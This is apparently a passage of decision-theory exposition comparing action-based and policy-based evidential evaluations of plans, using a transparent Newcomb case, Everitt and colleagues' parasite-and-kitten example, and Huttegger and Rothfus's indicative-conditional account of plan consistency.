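One way to evaluate a plan is to treat it as a *material conditional*, which is true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true. The agent's plan to look and then take one box, whatever it sees, is then equivalent to "I look and take one box", which is worth 990,000. The plan to look and take both is worth 11,000. Yet after looking, the agent will prefer to take both, whatever it has seen, so its ranking of the two plans reverses.

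Another of Everitt and colleagues' examples has a related problem. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them want to pet kittens. The agent has an even chance of having the parasite. Illness lowers utility by 10, and having a doctor remove the parasite lowers it by 4. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it will meet a kitten for certain if healthy, but only with probability 0.2 if infected. If it meets a kitten, it will leave the kitten alone with probability 0.8 if healthy and 0.2 if infected. The action-based value of skipping the doctor and petting no kitten is −4.3, so the agent sees the doctor. The policy-based value is −3.5, because leaving kittens alone is evidence of health, so the agent skips the doctor.

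But the −3.5 depends on an odd detail of the model, in which the agent chooses whether to pet a kitten even when there isn't one, and chooses "don't pet" half the time. If we count every agent that meets no kitten as following the policy, the value falls to −5.1 and the agent should see the doctor on either version. Infected agents usually meet no kitten, so most of them follow the policy by default. This makes the policy slight evidence of infection (the probability of infection given the policy is 0.51).

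Huttegger and Rothfus propose reading plans as *indicative* conditionals, as Richard Bradley describes them. To evaluate "if X, then Y", the agent considers Y on the assumption that X is in fact true. They require two things:

1. The agent prefers "if X, then Y" to "if X, then Z" exactly when it prefers "X and Y" to "X and Z".
2. When a plan has one instruction for each possible piece of news, its value is the sum of the values of those instructions.

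They prove that, under these conditions, an evidential agent's best plan remains best as the agent carries it out. If a better instruction were available for some piece of news, switching to it would increase the sum. So each instruction is already the best for its case, and by the first condition it will still be best when that news arrives. The agent's own choices can't cause a reversal under any reading, because the value of a plan already includes whatever its first act indicates. This is why an evidential agent has no trouble with Newcomb Insurance, where no news arrives between the two choices.

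The action-based formula also keeps an agent's plans consistent with its later choices. It gives each observation the same weight whatever the agent will do afterwards, so it assigns 501,000 to looking and taking both boxes, and 500,000 to looking and taking one. This ranking matches the choice the agent will make after looking. But neither figure is the utility of looking conditional on the later act. An evidential agent that also wants to satisfy the identity can use the action-based ranking only to predict that it will take both boxes. If it is certain of this, looking is worth 11,000.
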